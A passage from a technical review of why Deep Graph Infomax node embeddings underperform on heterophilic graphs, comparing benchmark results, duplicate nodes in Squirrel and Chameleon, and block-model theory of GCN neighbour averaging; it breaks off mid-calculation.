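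DGI embeddings are evaluated with a linear probe, so the closest feature-only baseline is another label-free embedding evaluated with the same kind of probe. Zhao and colleagues provide one for four graphs by replacing the GCN in their method with a second MLP, so that the model uses no edges.

| Graph | Feature-only embedding | DGI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 64.4 | 82.3 | +17.9 |
| Arxiv-year | 35.6 | 39.3 | +3.6 |
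| Chameleon (filtered) | 42.1 | 42.6 | +0.4 |
| Roman-Empire | 65.6 | 63.7 | −1.8 |

DGI gains 18 points from Cora's citations but nothing from Roman-Empire's edges, even though those edges are useful. Platonov and colleagues chose their new graphs, including Roman-Empire, partly so that networks using the edges would clearly beat a network without them. On Chameleon, the difference between DGI and the feature-only embedding is far smaller than the variation between runs, which was 4.5 points for the latter.

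A variant of the same experiment with two GCNs and no MLP reached only 32.8% on Roman-Empire, about half of DGI's score. It also reached only 56.2% on Cora, where GCN embeddings usually do well, so the training method probably fails without the MLP. The result is therefore poor evidence about GCN encoders in general.

On the university graphs, DGI scores far below a feature-only classifier. The MLP in *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reached 91.3% on Cornell, 93.9% on Wisconsin, 92.3% on Texas and 38.6% on Actor. These figures look high compared with those of Zhao and colleagues, and the splits may be easier. Even with 15 points subtracted from the MLP's scores, DGI trails by at least 18 points on all three university graphs. On Actor, it trails by 10 points without any subtraction.

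Zhong, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Network Embedding Beyond Homophily*, ran a comparison without labels at any stage. Their feature-only method was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features into a short vector and then reconstructs them. They grouped the embeddings of each method with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and measured how well the groups matched the classes. Some of the results, in percent, were:

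| Graph | Edge homophily | Autoencoder | DGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.11 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| Wisconsin | 0.20 | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| Actor | 0.22 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| Chameleon (original) | 0.23 | 35.7 | 27.8 |
| Cornell | 0.31 | 52.2 | 44.1 |
| Brazilian airports | 0.31 | 71.7 | 37.1 |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| DBLP | 0.80 | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

The autoencoder did better on seven of the nine graphs with low or middling homophily, and DGI did better or equally well on the three homophilic ones. Texas is an exception, but when Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on the Texas embeddings, the autoencoder led by 0.598 to 0.541. The airport graph, which joins airports with flights between them, is a special case because its only node feature is a number describing the airport's place in the network, which gives the autoencoder some information about the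 edges. Another caveat is that DGI's embeddings had only 16 numbers in this study, against 512 in the original work. Zhao and colleagues and the 2023 paper both found, for their own methods, that larger embeddings tend to help more on heterophilic graphs.

Embeddings that predict classes poorly can still contain other information. Zhong and colleagues also hid some of the edges and tested whether the embeddings could distinguish them from pairs of unconnected nodes. On Texas, a graph of linked web pages, DGI did best of thirteen methods, although its embeddings predicted the pages' classes poorly. It scored a hidden edge above an unconnected pair in 79% of comparisons, against 53% for the autoencoder and 50% for guessing.

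### Networks trained with labels

Zhao and colleagues tested a supervised graph network called FROND in a study of attacks on graphs. Its scores on the unattacked graphs provide a reference for comparison within the same paper.

| Graph | FROND, trained with labels | DGI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 63.2 | 45.3 | −17.9 |
| Texas | 74.3 | 58.5 | −15.8 |
| Wisconsin | 67.8 | 55.2 | −12.6 |
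| Actor | 35.1 | 28.3 | −6.8 |
| Amazon Photo (homophilic) | 92.9 | 91.6 | −1.3 |
| CiteSeer (homophilic) | 71.4 | 71.8 | +0.4 |

DGI nearly matches the supervised network on the two homophilic graphs and falls well behind on the others. However, Zhao and colleagues' label-free method beat FROND on all four heterophilic graphs, so the lack of labels cannot fully explain why DGI does worse.

FROND is not a GCN, and a GCN trained with labels also does badly on the university graphs. Maji and colleagues scored supervised models with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The GCN scored 31.7 on Cornell, 28.5 on Texas and 32.1 on Wisconsin, while the MLP scored 53.2, 56.7 and 60.9. These scores are not comparable with DGI's accuracies, but the GCN scores 21 to 29 points below the MLP even with labels, so much of DGI's loss on these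 graphs may come from its encoder.

On the filtered versions of Squirrel and Chameleon, DGI does about as well as a supervised GCN. DGI reaches 40.6% on Squirrel and 42.6% on Chameleon, while Platonov and colleagues measured 39.5% and 40.9% for the GCN and 36.6% and 36.7% for ResNet, their feature-only network. The versions of the graphs differ slightly, as Zhao and colleagues list 2,205 and 864 nodes and Platonov and colleagues list 2,223 and 890.

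Results for the same model on these graphs vary between papers. Luan and colleagues report 37.3% for a GCN on filtered Squirrel, and *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) reports 34.8%, so the three GCN scores span almost five points, more than DGI's shortfall from the best label-free method. The best supervised scores in the 2026 paper, from a network called GREAD, are 41.0% on Squirrel and 44.0% on Chameleon. Every method in these comparisons does poorly, with or without labels, so DGI's gap is small more because the task is hard than because its embeddings are good.

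On filtered Squirrel, though, the probe on DGI's embeddings scored about ten points higher than a linear classifier on the raw features, which reached only 30.1% in Luan and colleagues' tests. A two-layer MLP on the raw features reached 38.3%, so most of that advantage disappears once the classifier can be nonlinear.

### Duplicate pages in Squirrel and Chameleon

The original versions of Squirrel and Chameleon, which most papers used until 2023, have a serious error: many of their nodes are duplicates. Platonov and colleagues noticed many groups of nodes with the same neighbours and exactly the same monthly traffic. In Squirrel, for example, 48 nodes all had 370,193 visits and the same 15 neighbours. Traffic ranges up to about 850,000, so this many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. Duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277.

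Duplicates of the same page appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can label a test node correctly by copying the label of a training node with the same neighbours, without learning anything about traffic. GraphSAGE, a network that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', reached 74.9% accuracy on Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2% on its other nodes. On Squirrel it reached 51.7% and 34.7%.

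Almost every group has one node with the same traffic and outgoing links, but also some incoming links. Platonov and colleagues suspect that this is the real page. They removed the other nodes in each group and ran the models again. The table shows some of their results for supervised networks, along with two label-free methods. The label-free methods' original scores are from Xiao and colleagues' 2023 paper, which introduced GraphACL, and their filtered scores are from Zhao and colleagues.

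| Method | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (labels) | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.2 | 40.9 |
| FSGNN (labels) | 68.9 | 35.9 | 77.9 | 40.6 |
| GloGNN (labels) | 61.2 | 35.1 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| FAGCN (labels) | 47.6 | 41.1 | 64.2 | 41.9 |
| GraphACL (no labels) | 54.1 | 35.5 | 69.1 | 38.6 |
| DGI (no labels) | 26.4 | 40.6 | 60.3 | 42.6 |

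After the graphs were filtered, FSGNN, a model designed for heterophilic graphs, fell from first place among 17 supervised models to tenth on Squirrel and fourth on Chameleon. Filtering changes the results just as much for label-free methods. GraphACL beat DGI by 28 points on the original Squirrel and 9 on the original Chameleon, but DGI led by 5 and 4 points on the filtered versions. Any claim about DGI's loss of quality that relies on the original Squirrel is therefore unreliable.

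DGI's jump from 26.4% to 40.6% on Squirrel is too large to attribute to filtering alone, because the score of a GCN trained with labels barely changed. The lower DGI score comes from the 2022 paper, which used different splits and probably different tuning.

Crocodile comes from the same collection of Wikipedia articles, and Zhao and colleagues used it without filtering. Platonov and colleagues examined only the six graphs that were standard at the time, which did not include Crocodile. The 19-point gap on Crocodile resembles the gap on the original Squirrel, where DGI was also last, so it could have the same cause. I would give it little weight until someone checks Crocodile for duplicates.

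### Graphs with about 200 nodes

A test set with 20% of the nodes contains only about 37 of the 183 pages in Texas or Cornell and 50 of the 251 in Wisconsin, so one page more or less changes accuracy by 2.7 or 2 points. If the true accuracy is 45%, chance alone produces a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{37}} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8 points, for a single test set. Researchers average over ten splits, but the splits reuse the same 183 pages, so the averages are less reliable than ten independent tests would be. The method of Zhao and colleagues scored 71.4% on Cornell in one of their experiments and 73.8% in another.

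Some reported margins are too small to be standard deviations of individual results. The 2023 paper gives GraphACL's accuracy on Texas as 71.08 ± 0.34. With 37 test pages, ten results that are not all identical must have a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points, so 0.34 must measure something else, such as the variation between averages.

The classes are also very unequal in size. One class in Texas has a single page, which cannot be in both the training and the test set. Accuracy depends mostly on the common classes, and Platonov and colleagues call it misleading for data like this.

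DGI's deficits of 20 to 30 points on these graphs are too large to be noise, and the supervised and feature-only comparisons support the same conclusion. But the three graphs come from one source and describe similar web pages, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. They also can't reliably show which of two methods is better when the scores are a few points apart.

### Better text features

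Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings have over 22,000 nodes each and avoid most of these problems. But the size of the loss also depends on what the node features contain. Maji and colleagues kept the two graphs fixed and compared fastText features with features from language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. FastText gives every word one fixed vector, while the language models' vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. For Amazon-Ratings, the text was the product's title. They tested seven supervised graph networks and an MLP.

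The table gives macro F1 on Roman-Empire. GAT, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GCN-sep is a GCN that keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours'.

| Model | fastText | BERT | RoBERTa | Largest gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 53.4 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 23.0 |
| GAT | 39.0 | 48.7 | 52.6 | 13.7 |
| GCN | 65.1 | 64.3 | 68.6 | 3.6 |
| GCN-sep | 83.4 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 2.4 |

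On Roman-Empire, replacing fastText features with BERT features raised the graph networks' scores by between 2.4 and 13.7 points, and the MLP's by 23. The order of the graph networks stayed much the same. But the GCN, which beat the MLP by about 12 points with fastText, lost to it by 12 with BERT. Because the MLP uses only node features, the choice of features determines whether the graph's edges appear to help or hurt a GCN.

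The graph was still useful with BERT features, since GCN-sep beat the MLP by more than 9 points. BERT reads the whole sentence, so its vector for a word already contains much of what the word's neighbours in the graph could add. The edges held further information, but the plain GCN could not use it without damaging what the BERT vectors already contained. Maji and colleagues' GCN even had a residual connection, which passes each layer's input on to the next, whereas DGI's usual encoder has none.

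On Amazon-Ratings the gains were smaller, from 0.2 points for GCN-sep to 6.8 for GAT, perhaps because product titles are short. The MLP's score rose from 41.3 to 44.6 and the GCN's from 44.2 to 45.3.

Maji and colleagues did not train DGI, so the effect of richer features on its embeddings is unknown. The published DGI score on Roman-Empire uses the standard features, which are fixed word vectors. If DGI's encoder behaves like the supervised GCN, richer features would raise the feature-only score far more than DGI's, and the loss would grow well beyond the current 2 points.

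### Artificial graphs with adjustable homophily

Real graphs differ in size, features and labels as well as homophily, so a comparison between them cannot show what homophily itself does. Zhong and colleagues built ten artificial graphs to isolate it. Each has ten classes of 500 nodes, and each node has two features, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on its class. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability $p_{\text{in}}$, and two nodes of different classes share one with probability $p_{\text{out}}$. With equal classes, the expected edge homophily is close to

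$$h = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}} + 9\,p_{\text{out}}}.$$

They raised $h$ in steps from almost 0 to 0.9, kept the average number of neighbours constant, and measured clustering accuracy as before.

This experiment did not include DGI. The most similar method tested was Graph Barlow Twins, which also trains a GCN encoder without labels but uses a different loss, one that makes the embeddings of two altered copies of the graph agree. Its accuracy was high when nearly all edges joined nodes of the same class and fell sharply as $h$ decreased. The other methods that used the edges followed the same trend, including node2vec and H2GCN, which was designed for heterophilic graphs and which Zhong and colleagues trained without labels. The autoencoder ignores edges, so its accuracy stayed level, and below $h = 0.5$ it clearly beat all the other methods in this comparison.

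That crossing point corresponds to an adjusted homophily of about 0.44, because chance agreement with ten equal classes is 0.1 and adjusted homophily is therefore $(h - 0.1)/0.9$. At $h = 0.4$, a node has four times as many neighbours from its own class as chance would give it, and each other class supplies only about 7% of its neighbours. These graphs are still homophilic by the adjusted measure, yet the edges already hurt the label-free methods more than they helped.

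The crossing point of 0.5 is specific to this design, because the autoencoder's accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are in their two features. Noisier features would lower that accuracy at every $h$ and move the crossing point to a lower $h$, and clearer features would do the opposite. DGI's crossing point may also be different, since Zhong and colleagues tested a different loss.

The design also spreads a node's other-class neighbours evenly over nine classes, whereas real heterophilic graphs are often more regular. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) tests regular patterns by adding more and more edges between classes to real graphs, including Squirrel and Chameleon. The edges follow a fixed rule, so that nodes of one class tend to link to the same other classes. A GCN trained with labels at each stage first lost accuracy, as the new edges disturbed the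 existing pattern, then improved as the new pattern took over. With enough added edges its accuracy approached 100%, although most neighbours belonged to other classes.

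## When averaging over neighbours destroys class information

DGI's GCN encoder may cause much of its drop in quality on heterophilic graphs, since a GCN does badly on the university graphs even when it trains with labels. Averaging over neighbours removes noise, but it can also cancel the differences between classes. How much it cancels depends less on homophily than on how regular the neighbourhoods are and how many neighbours a node has.

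### Graph convolution as a low-pass filter

Take a single feature and treat it as a signal, one number at every node. The normalised Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ holds the degrees, measures how much a signal $x$ changes along the edges:

$$x^\top L\,x = \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}\left(\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2.$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ are patterns on the graph, and every signal is a weighted sum of them. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a pattern acts as its frequency, ranging from 0 for the smoothest pattern to at most 2. It reaches 2 only if part of the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes form two groups and every edge runs between them.

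Multiplying a signal by $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ multiplies each pattern by $1-\lambda$. Smooth patterns pass almost unchanged, patterns with $\lambda$ near 1 nearly vanish, and those with $\lambda$ near 2 keep their size but change sign. NT and Maehara (2019) point out in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* that this resembles a band-stop filter, which removes the middle of the range. They also prove that the self-connections a GCN adds shrink every nonzero eigenvalue. The roughest patterns then lose strength too, and the layer acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps what neighbours have in common.

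The square with corners A, B, A, B shows the effect if A has the value +1 and B has −1. Every corner has two neighbours, so a GCN layer averages its value with theirs, each with weight 1/3, and an A corner ends up with $(1 - 1 - 1)/3 = -1/3$. The label signal shrinks to a third of its size and changes sign. In terms of frequency, the self-connections move the alternating pattern from $\lambda = 2$ to $4/3$, which gives the same factor, $1 - 4/3 = -1/3$. Averaging three values reduces the standard deviation of independent noise only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, of the original. The signal shrinks more than the noise, so the classes become harder to separate. The change of sign does no harm, because a linear probe can use a negative weight.

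NT and Maehara tested the low-pass account on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. They rebuilt the node features from only the smoothest patterns and trained a two-layer MLP on them. Accuracy tended to peak within the smoothest 20% of the patterns, and on Cora, adding rougher ones only lowered it. A fixed filter therefore provides much of the accuracy on these graphs, which fits the high scores of DGI's untrained encoder. But the theory assumes that the useful part of the features is smooth and the rest is noise, and the test covers only homophilic citation graphs.

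Class information in a heterophilic graph does not necessarily lie in rough patterns, as *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) stresses. In a ring of six nodes labelled A, B, C, A, B, C, no edge joins two nodes of the same class, so edge homophily is 0, as in the square. Averaging each node with its two neighbours always combines one A, one B and one C, so all six embeddings have the same expected value and the class signal disappears. A ring in which eighteen classes follow one another also has an edge homophily of 0, but a feature that rises and falls gradually with the class is smooth along the edges and keeps about 96% of its size after averaging.

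### A two-class block model

The effect of averaging can be calculated in the contextual stochastic block model, a random graph in which node features and edge probabilities both depend on class labels. The simplified version here is an illustration and does not describe any real graph. It has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A node's feature is $y\,m$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each of its $d$ neighbours has the same class as the node with probability $h$.

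Such calculations usually simplify the network as well. The analysis in *Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025) replaces the GCN's weights with a plain average, drops the learned matrix and the nonlinearity, and treats only two classes. The paper lists these as limits, and they also apply here.

A node's own feature contributes $m$ to the sum in the direction of its class, and each neighbour contributes $(2h-1)m$ on average. After averaging over the node and its neighbours, the class signal is therefore

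$$m\cdot\frac{1 + d(2h-1)}{d+1},$$

and the variance around it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{d+1} + \frac{4\,d\,h(1-h)\,m^2}{(d+1)^2}.$$

The first term is the feature noise, which shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. The second term arises because neighbour labels are random. For example, one node may have three same-class neighbours out of four, while another node in the same class has only one. This term is largest at $h = 0.5$ and is zero if neighbours always or never share the node's class.

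The table uses $m = \sigma = 1$. Accuracy is the share of nodes on the correct side of a boundary at zero, after allowing for a change of sign.

| Neighbours | $h$ | Class signal | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.59 | about 50% |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.44 | 0.51 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 99.9% |
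| 20 | 0.375 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.1 | −0.71 | 0.25 | 99.7% |

Averaging does the most harm when neighbourhoods are mixed. With four neighbours and $h = 0.375$, it leaves nothing of a feature that alone classified 84% of nodes correctly. Strong heterophily lowers that accuracy by three points with four neighbours. With twenty, accuracy is almost as high under strong heterophily as under strong homophily. Luan, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?*, found the same pattern in a block model that also lets the two classes differ in degree and in noise, and named it the mid-homophily pitfall.

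The signal vanishes at $h = 1/2 - 1/(2d)$. With $C$ classes, and other-class neighbours spread evenly among them, the corresponding point is

$$h = \frac{1}{C} - \frac{C-1}{C\,d}.$$

Without the self-connection, the worst value of $h$ is $1/C$. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that counting same-class neighbours gives no information about the classes at this value. With the self-connection, the ring labelled A, B, C has $C = 3$ and $d = 2$, which gives $h = 0$. *What Is Missing In Homophily?* (2024) also finds a worst value slightly below $1/C$, close to $1/(C+1)$.

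A low score after averaging can mean that the edges contain little class information or that the layer fails to use it. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, show how to distinguish these cases. In their version of the block model, the information in the graph is measured by the square of a signal strength, and this square is about $d(2h-1)^2$ in the notation used here. Because of the square, heterophily is as informative as homophily of the same strength. With four neighbours, the value is 2.56 at both $h = 0.9$ and $h = 0.1$, but 0.25 at $h = 0.375$. Without labels, no method can recover the classes if this value and a similar one for the features add up to less than 1.

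So at $h = 0.375$ the edges carry little class information, while at $h = 0.1$ they carry more but the GCN layer uses it poorly. The layer adds a node's own feature to those of its neighbours, which mostly have the opposite sign, so the two partly cancel. Averaging over the neighbours alone would give 91% accuracy instead of 81%. Subtracting the neighbours' features from the node's own would give 95%, the same as in the homophilic case. The GCN rule cannot do this because it gives a node and its neighbours weights of the same sign.

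Duranthon and Zdeborová also show that, as the signal in the graph grows, the error falls at the best possible rate only with two or more convolution steps. DGI's encoder for the citation graphs has one layer, though Duranthon and Zdeborová's result is for a network trained with labels.

### When neighbourhoods are consistent

Ma, Liu and colleagues argue in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* that a GCN can handle heterophily if each class has its own typical neighbourhood. Suppose a node's class determines the distribution of its neighbours' labels, and each neighbour's label determines the distribution of its features. The average over many neighbours then lies close to a value that depends only on the node's class, even if most neighbours belong to other classes. If the neighbour distributions differ between classes, the averages also differ and a linear classifier can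 separate them.

For the two-class block model, Ma and colleagues prove that averaging over neighbours lowers the error of a linear classifier if a node's degree exceeds

$$\frac{(p+q)^2}{(p-q)^2} = \frac{1}{(2h-1)^2},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of an edge within a class and between the classes. At $h = 0.1$ or $0.9$ this is 1.56 (the paper prints 1.23), so two neighbours would be enough.

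That threshold is too low, because the derivation leaves out the variance from random neighbour labels. With it, the ratio of signal to noise improves only if

$$d > \frac{1 + 4h(1-h)\,m^2/\sigma^2}{(2h-1)^2}.$$

At $h = 0.1$ the threshold rises to 2.1 for $m = \sigma$ and to 3.8 for $m = 2\sigma$. The better the features separate the classes on their own, the more neighbours a node needs before averaging helps.

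Their experiments with added cross-class edges support the main claim. When they added enough regular edges to lower Cora's edge homophily to 0.25, a GCN reached 86% accuracy, more than on the original graph. They then placed a growing share of the added edges at random. At the same homophily, accuracy fell as the random share rose. When all the added edges were random, accuracy kept falling as they added more. They distinguish good from bad heterophily. Weiss (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Neighborhood Aggregation for Heterophilous Graphs*, calls heterophily informative if the pattern of cross-class edges helps to identify a node's class, and adversarial if those edges only dilute the class signal.

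Luan and colleagues object that Ma and colleagues' argument considers only how close together nodes of the same class lie. If two nodes of different classes have the same mix of neighbours, averaging makes them indistinguishable. This is a fair criticism of the theorem about same-class nodes, but Ma and colleagues do state that the neighbour distributions must differ between classes.

### More than two classes

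Edge homophily says little about whether neighbour distributions differ once there are many classes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, extended the block model to any pattern of connections between classes. Write $\hat m_k$ for the list of shares that each class has among the neighbours of a class-$k$ node. If all classes have the average degree $\bar D$, one round of averaging multiplies the separation between classes $k$ and $t$, relative to the noise, by

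$$F_{kt} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar D}{2}}\;\lVert \hat m_k - \hat m_t\rVert.$$

Averaging helps if this gain is above 1. For two classes, the condition reduces to Ma and colleagues' threshold.

In a graph with five classes and no same-class edges, the gain from averaging depends on which classes link to each other. If each class links to just one other class, and no two classes link to the same one, the gain is $\sqrt{\bar D}$, so averaging helps with as few as two neighbours. If each class spreads its edges evenly over the other four, the gain is $\sqrt{\bar D}/4$, and averaging helps only above 16 neighbours. With ten classes, as in Zhong and colleagues' artificial graphs, an even spread raises the threshold to 81 neighbours, which probably helps to explain why methods that used the edges did so badly there at low homophily. However, the formula assumes that the class centres are at right angles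 to each other, which is impossible for ten classes with two features.

Wang and colleagues slightly varied the neighbour pattern in a simulation with five classes and an average degree of 25. When the share of same-class neighbours was 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18, the GCN's accuracy was 89.2%, 71.8% and 59.9% respectively, against 71.1% for an MLP. At a share of 0.20, the formula gives a gain of at least 1.2 for every pair of classes, yet the GCN barely beat the MLP. The formula leaves out the variance from random neighbour labels. Including it brings the gain slightly below 1 for some pairs and slightly above 1 for others, which matches the nearly equal accuracy of the two models.

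They also computed the gains for real graphs. Both models had the same settings and trained with labels.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.7 | 90.0 | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| Arxiv-year | 36.4 | 42.4 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 50.6 | 48.0 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Actor | 35.0 | 30.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The GCN's advantage over the MLP falls in the same order as the gains, but the threshold of 1 does not hold for real graphs. Wang and colleagues lower it to about 0.2 for these, arguing that the features of connected nodes are correlated, and a threshold adjusted in this way is weak evidence. Squirrel does not fit either. Its gains, 0.41 and 0.08, are almost the same as those of Amazon-Ratings, but on Squirrel the GCN led the MLP by 24 points. The score suggests that Wang and colleagues used the original Squirrel, whose duplicate pages would explain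 the lead.

### Nodes of one class with different neighbourhoods

All of these results assume that nodes of one class have similar neighbourhoods. If they do not, the previously harmless change of sign becomes a serious problem. Suppose that in the two-class model every node has 20 neighbours, but half the nodes of each class have $h = 0.9$ and the other half have $h = 0.1$. The class signal is 0.81 for the first half and −0.71 for the second. The classes are almost perfectly separable within each half, but the signal averages 0.05 over all nodes, so a linear probe on this feature does little better than guessing.

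Wang and colleagues prove a milder version of this. If each node's neighbour distribution deviates from its class's distribution by random noise with variance $\delta^2$, separability falls as if the average degree were divided by $1 + r\delta^2$. Because $r$ grows with the degree and with the separation of the features, high-degree graphs lose more of their advantage. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* likewise attributes the harm more to variation within classes than to low homophily, citing a 2024 study by Lee and co-workers.

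Differences in degree can cause the same trouble even if $h$ is the same for every node. At $h = 0.4$, a node with two neighbours has a class signal of $+0.20$, because its own feature outweighs theirs. A node with 20 neighbours has a signal of $-0.14$. A linear boundary that suits well-connected nodes is therefore wrong for poorly connected ones. The actual GCN weights add to this by making the length of an embedding depend on the degrees of the node and its neighbours.

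### The concentration theorem

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Pass Contrastive Learning Can Work for Both Homophilic and Heterophilic Graph*, formalised the idea of consistent neighbourhoods in a theorem that allows for a nonlinearity. They use it to justify a label-free training method that treats nodes with similar embeddings as genuine pairs. The layer, $Z = \sigma(D^{-1}AXW)$, takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$, and applies an activation function such as ReLU.

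The theorem assumes that a node's class determines the distribution of its features, that its neighbours' labels are independent draws from a distribution fixed by that class, and that no feature vector is longer than some bound $R$. Under these conditions, nodes of the same class have the same expected embedding. For ReLU, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every entry of a node's embedding also satisfies

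$$\bigl|Z_{ik} - \mathbb{E}[Z_{ik}]\bigr| \le R\,\max_k\lVert w_k\rVert\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{D_{ii}}},$$

where $K$ is the size of the embedding, $w_k$ is a column of $W$ and $D_{ii}$ counts the node's connections, including the one to itself. Embeddings of one class therefore gather around a common point, and more tightly as the degree grows. The result holds for any $W$, trained or untrained, and for homophilic and heterophilic graphs alike.

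The bound is loose at the degrees common in the test graphs. A ReLU output lies between zero and $R\max_k\lVert w_k\rVert$, so no entry can miss its expected value by more than that anyway. The theorem improves on this limit only when the square root is below 1, which requires at least 20 connections with DGI's 512 dimensions and 95% confidence. Cornell has about three neighbours per page, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there.

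The claim about expected embeddings also needs correcting. A node's own label is fixed rather than drawn at random from the neighbour distribution, so with a self-connection the expected embedding depends on the node's degree, as the signals of $+0.20$ and $-0.14$ above show. The theorem concerns only closeness within a class. If two classes have the same neighbour distribution and a node's own feature has little weight, the embeddings of both classes gather around nearly the same point.

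### Newer conditions for when convolution helps

Weiss proves that in the dense block model, where the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the graph, averaging multiplies the class signal by $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which equals $2h-1$. The self-connection has a negligible effect, and strong heterophily reverses the signal but hardly weakens it. In his experiments, though, the GCN was 22 to 33 points less accurate than an MLP on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell. These graphs are far from dense, with about three neighbours per page, so a node's own feature still cancels much of what its neighbours contribute. Ma and colleagues also found that the neighbourhoods of different classes in Cornell are hard to tell apart. Both explanations could hold, and the graphs are too small to separate them.

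Weiss also examined weighted averages. These preserve the sign of the signal only if each same-class neighbour has more than $q/p$ times the weight of each other neighbour. For $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.4$, equal weights multiply the signal by −0.6, while favouring same-class neighbours eight to one multiplies it by $+1/3$. A moderate preference for same-class neighbours can therefore preserve the sign but leave a weaker signal than equal weights.

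Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, derive a condition for single nodes. If all degrees equal $d$, one averaging step without self-connections improves a node's signal-to-noise ratio if

$$\sum_c s_c^2 > \frac{\rho}{d} + (1-\rho),$$

where $s_c$ is the share of class $c$ among its neighbours and $\rho$ is the share of the feature noise that is independent from node to node. The left side is the chance that two randomly drawn neighbours have the same class, so neighbours have to agree with each other but need not agree with the node. With four neighbours split evenly between two classes, averaging helps only if more than two thirds of the noise is independent. The general form of the condition predicted correctly for 80–90% of nodes whether a GCN would beat a feature-only network.

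Rubin and colleagues also prove that the best graphs for such averaging consist of separate clusters, each containing either a single class or two classes with edges only between them. The alternating square is a cluster of the second kind, and a GCN does badly on it only because each node's two neighbours are too few to outweigh its self-connection. In a larger cluster with 20 neighbours per node, the signal would keep 90% of its size.

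Luan and colleagues identified a gap in this condition. If nodes of classes A and C link only to nodes of class B, the neighbours of each A or C node all share a class, but averaging over them makes A and C indistinguishable.

How much averaging helps also depends on how well the features separate the classes. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a result showing that if the distance between the class centres is small enough compared with $\sqrt{\log n/(n(p+q))}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, a GCN misclassifies a constant share of the nodes however large the graph is.

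A GCN can also fail on a graph with perfect homophily. In *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025) made two separate copies of Cora and gave each copy its own class, so every edge joined nodes of the same class. When both copies had the same features, a GCN did no better than guessing. Each paper and its duplicate had the same features and the same neighbours' features, so their embeddings were identical. With random features, which contain no information about the classes, the GCN did well.

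Ayday and colleagues explain this with an exact formula for the error of linear graph networks. The formula sums one term for each frequency, and the total is lowest when every pattern is as strong in the embeddings as in the target. A graph convolution multiplies the strength each pattern already has in the features, so it cannot add a missing pattern.

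## What training without labels rewards

Some networks can learn from labels to ignore or even subtract misleading neighbours. FAGCN, for example, gives every edge a weight that can be positive or negative. If adding a neighbour's features leads to a wrong prediction, the classification loss rises and training lowers the weight. *Why Node-wise Gates Fail Without Labels* (Li, Yang and Chen, 2026) points out that several supervised networks that adapt to each node depend on this signal. DGI trains without it. DGI's loss does not penalise an embedding for mixing up two classes if real neighbourhoods remain easy to distinguish from shuffled ones, so the objective could lower quality on heterophilic graphs even with a better encoder than a GCN.

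### The pretext task in the two-class block model

The block model from the previous section, with class signal $m$, feature noise $\sigma$, $d$ neighbours and homophily $h$, shows roughly how much information DGI's pretext task can use. The calculation also assumes that the two classes are equally large, that neighbours' labels are independent, and that the encoder takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours before applying a nonlinearity. It is illustrative and does not describe a real graph or an actual run of DGI.

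The averaged feature has a mean of zero over the whole graph, with or without shuffling, because the two classes cancel. The real and shuffled graphs differ in how far the values spread around zero. If a node and its neighbours mostly share a class, their features add up to a large positive or negative number, and if their classes are random, the features partly cancel. The mean square of the class part is

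$$m^2\,\frac{\bigl(1+d(2h-1)\bigr)^2 + 4\,d\,h(1-h)}{(d+1)^2}$$

in the real graph and $m^2/(d+1)$ in the shuffled one. Feature noise adds the same amount, $\sigma^2/(d+1)$, to both. With $m = 1$, the formulas give these values:

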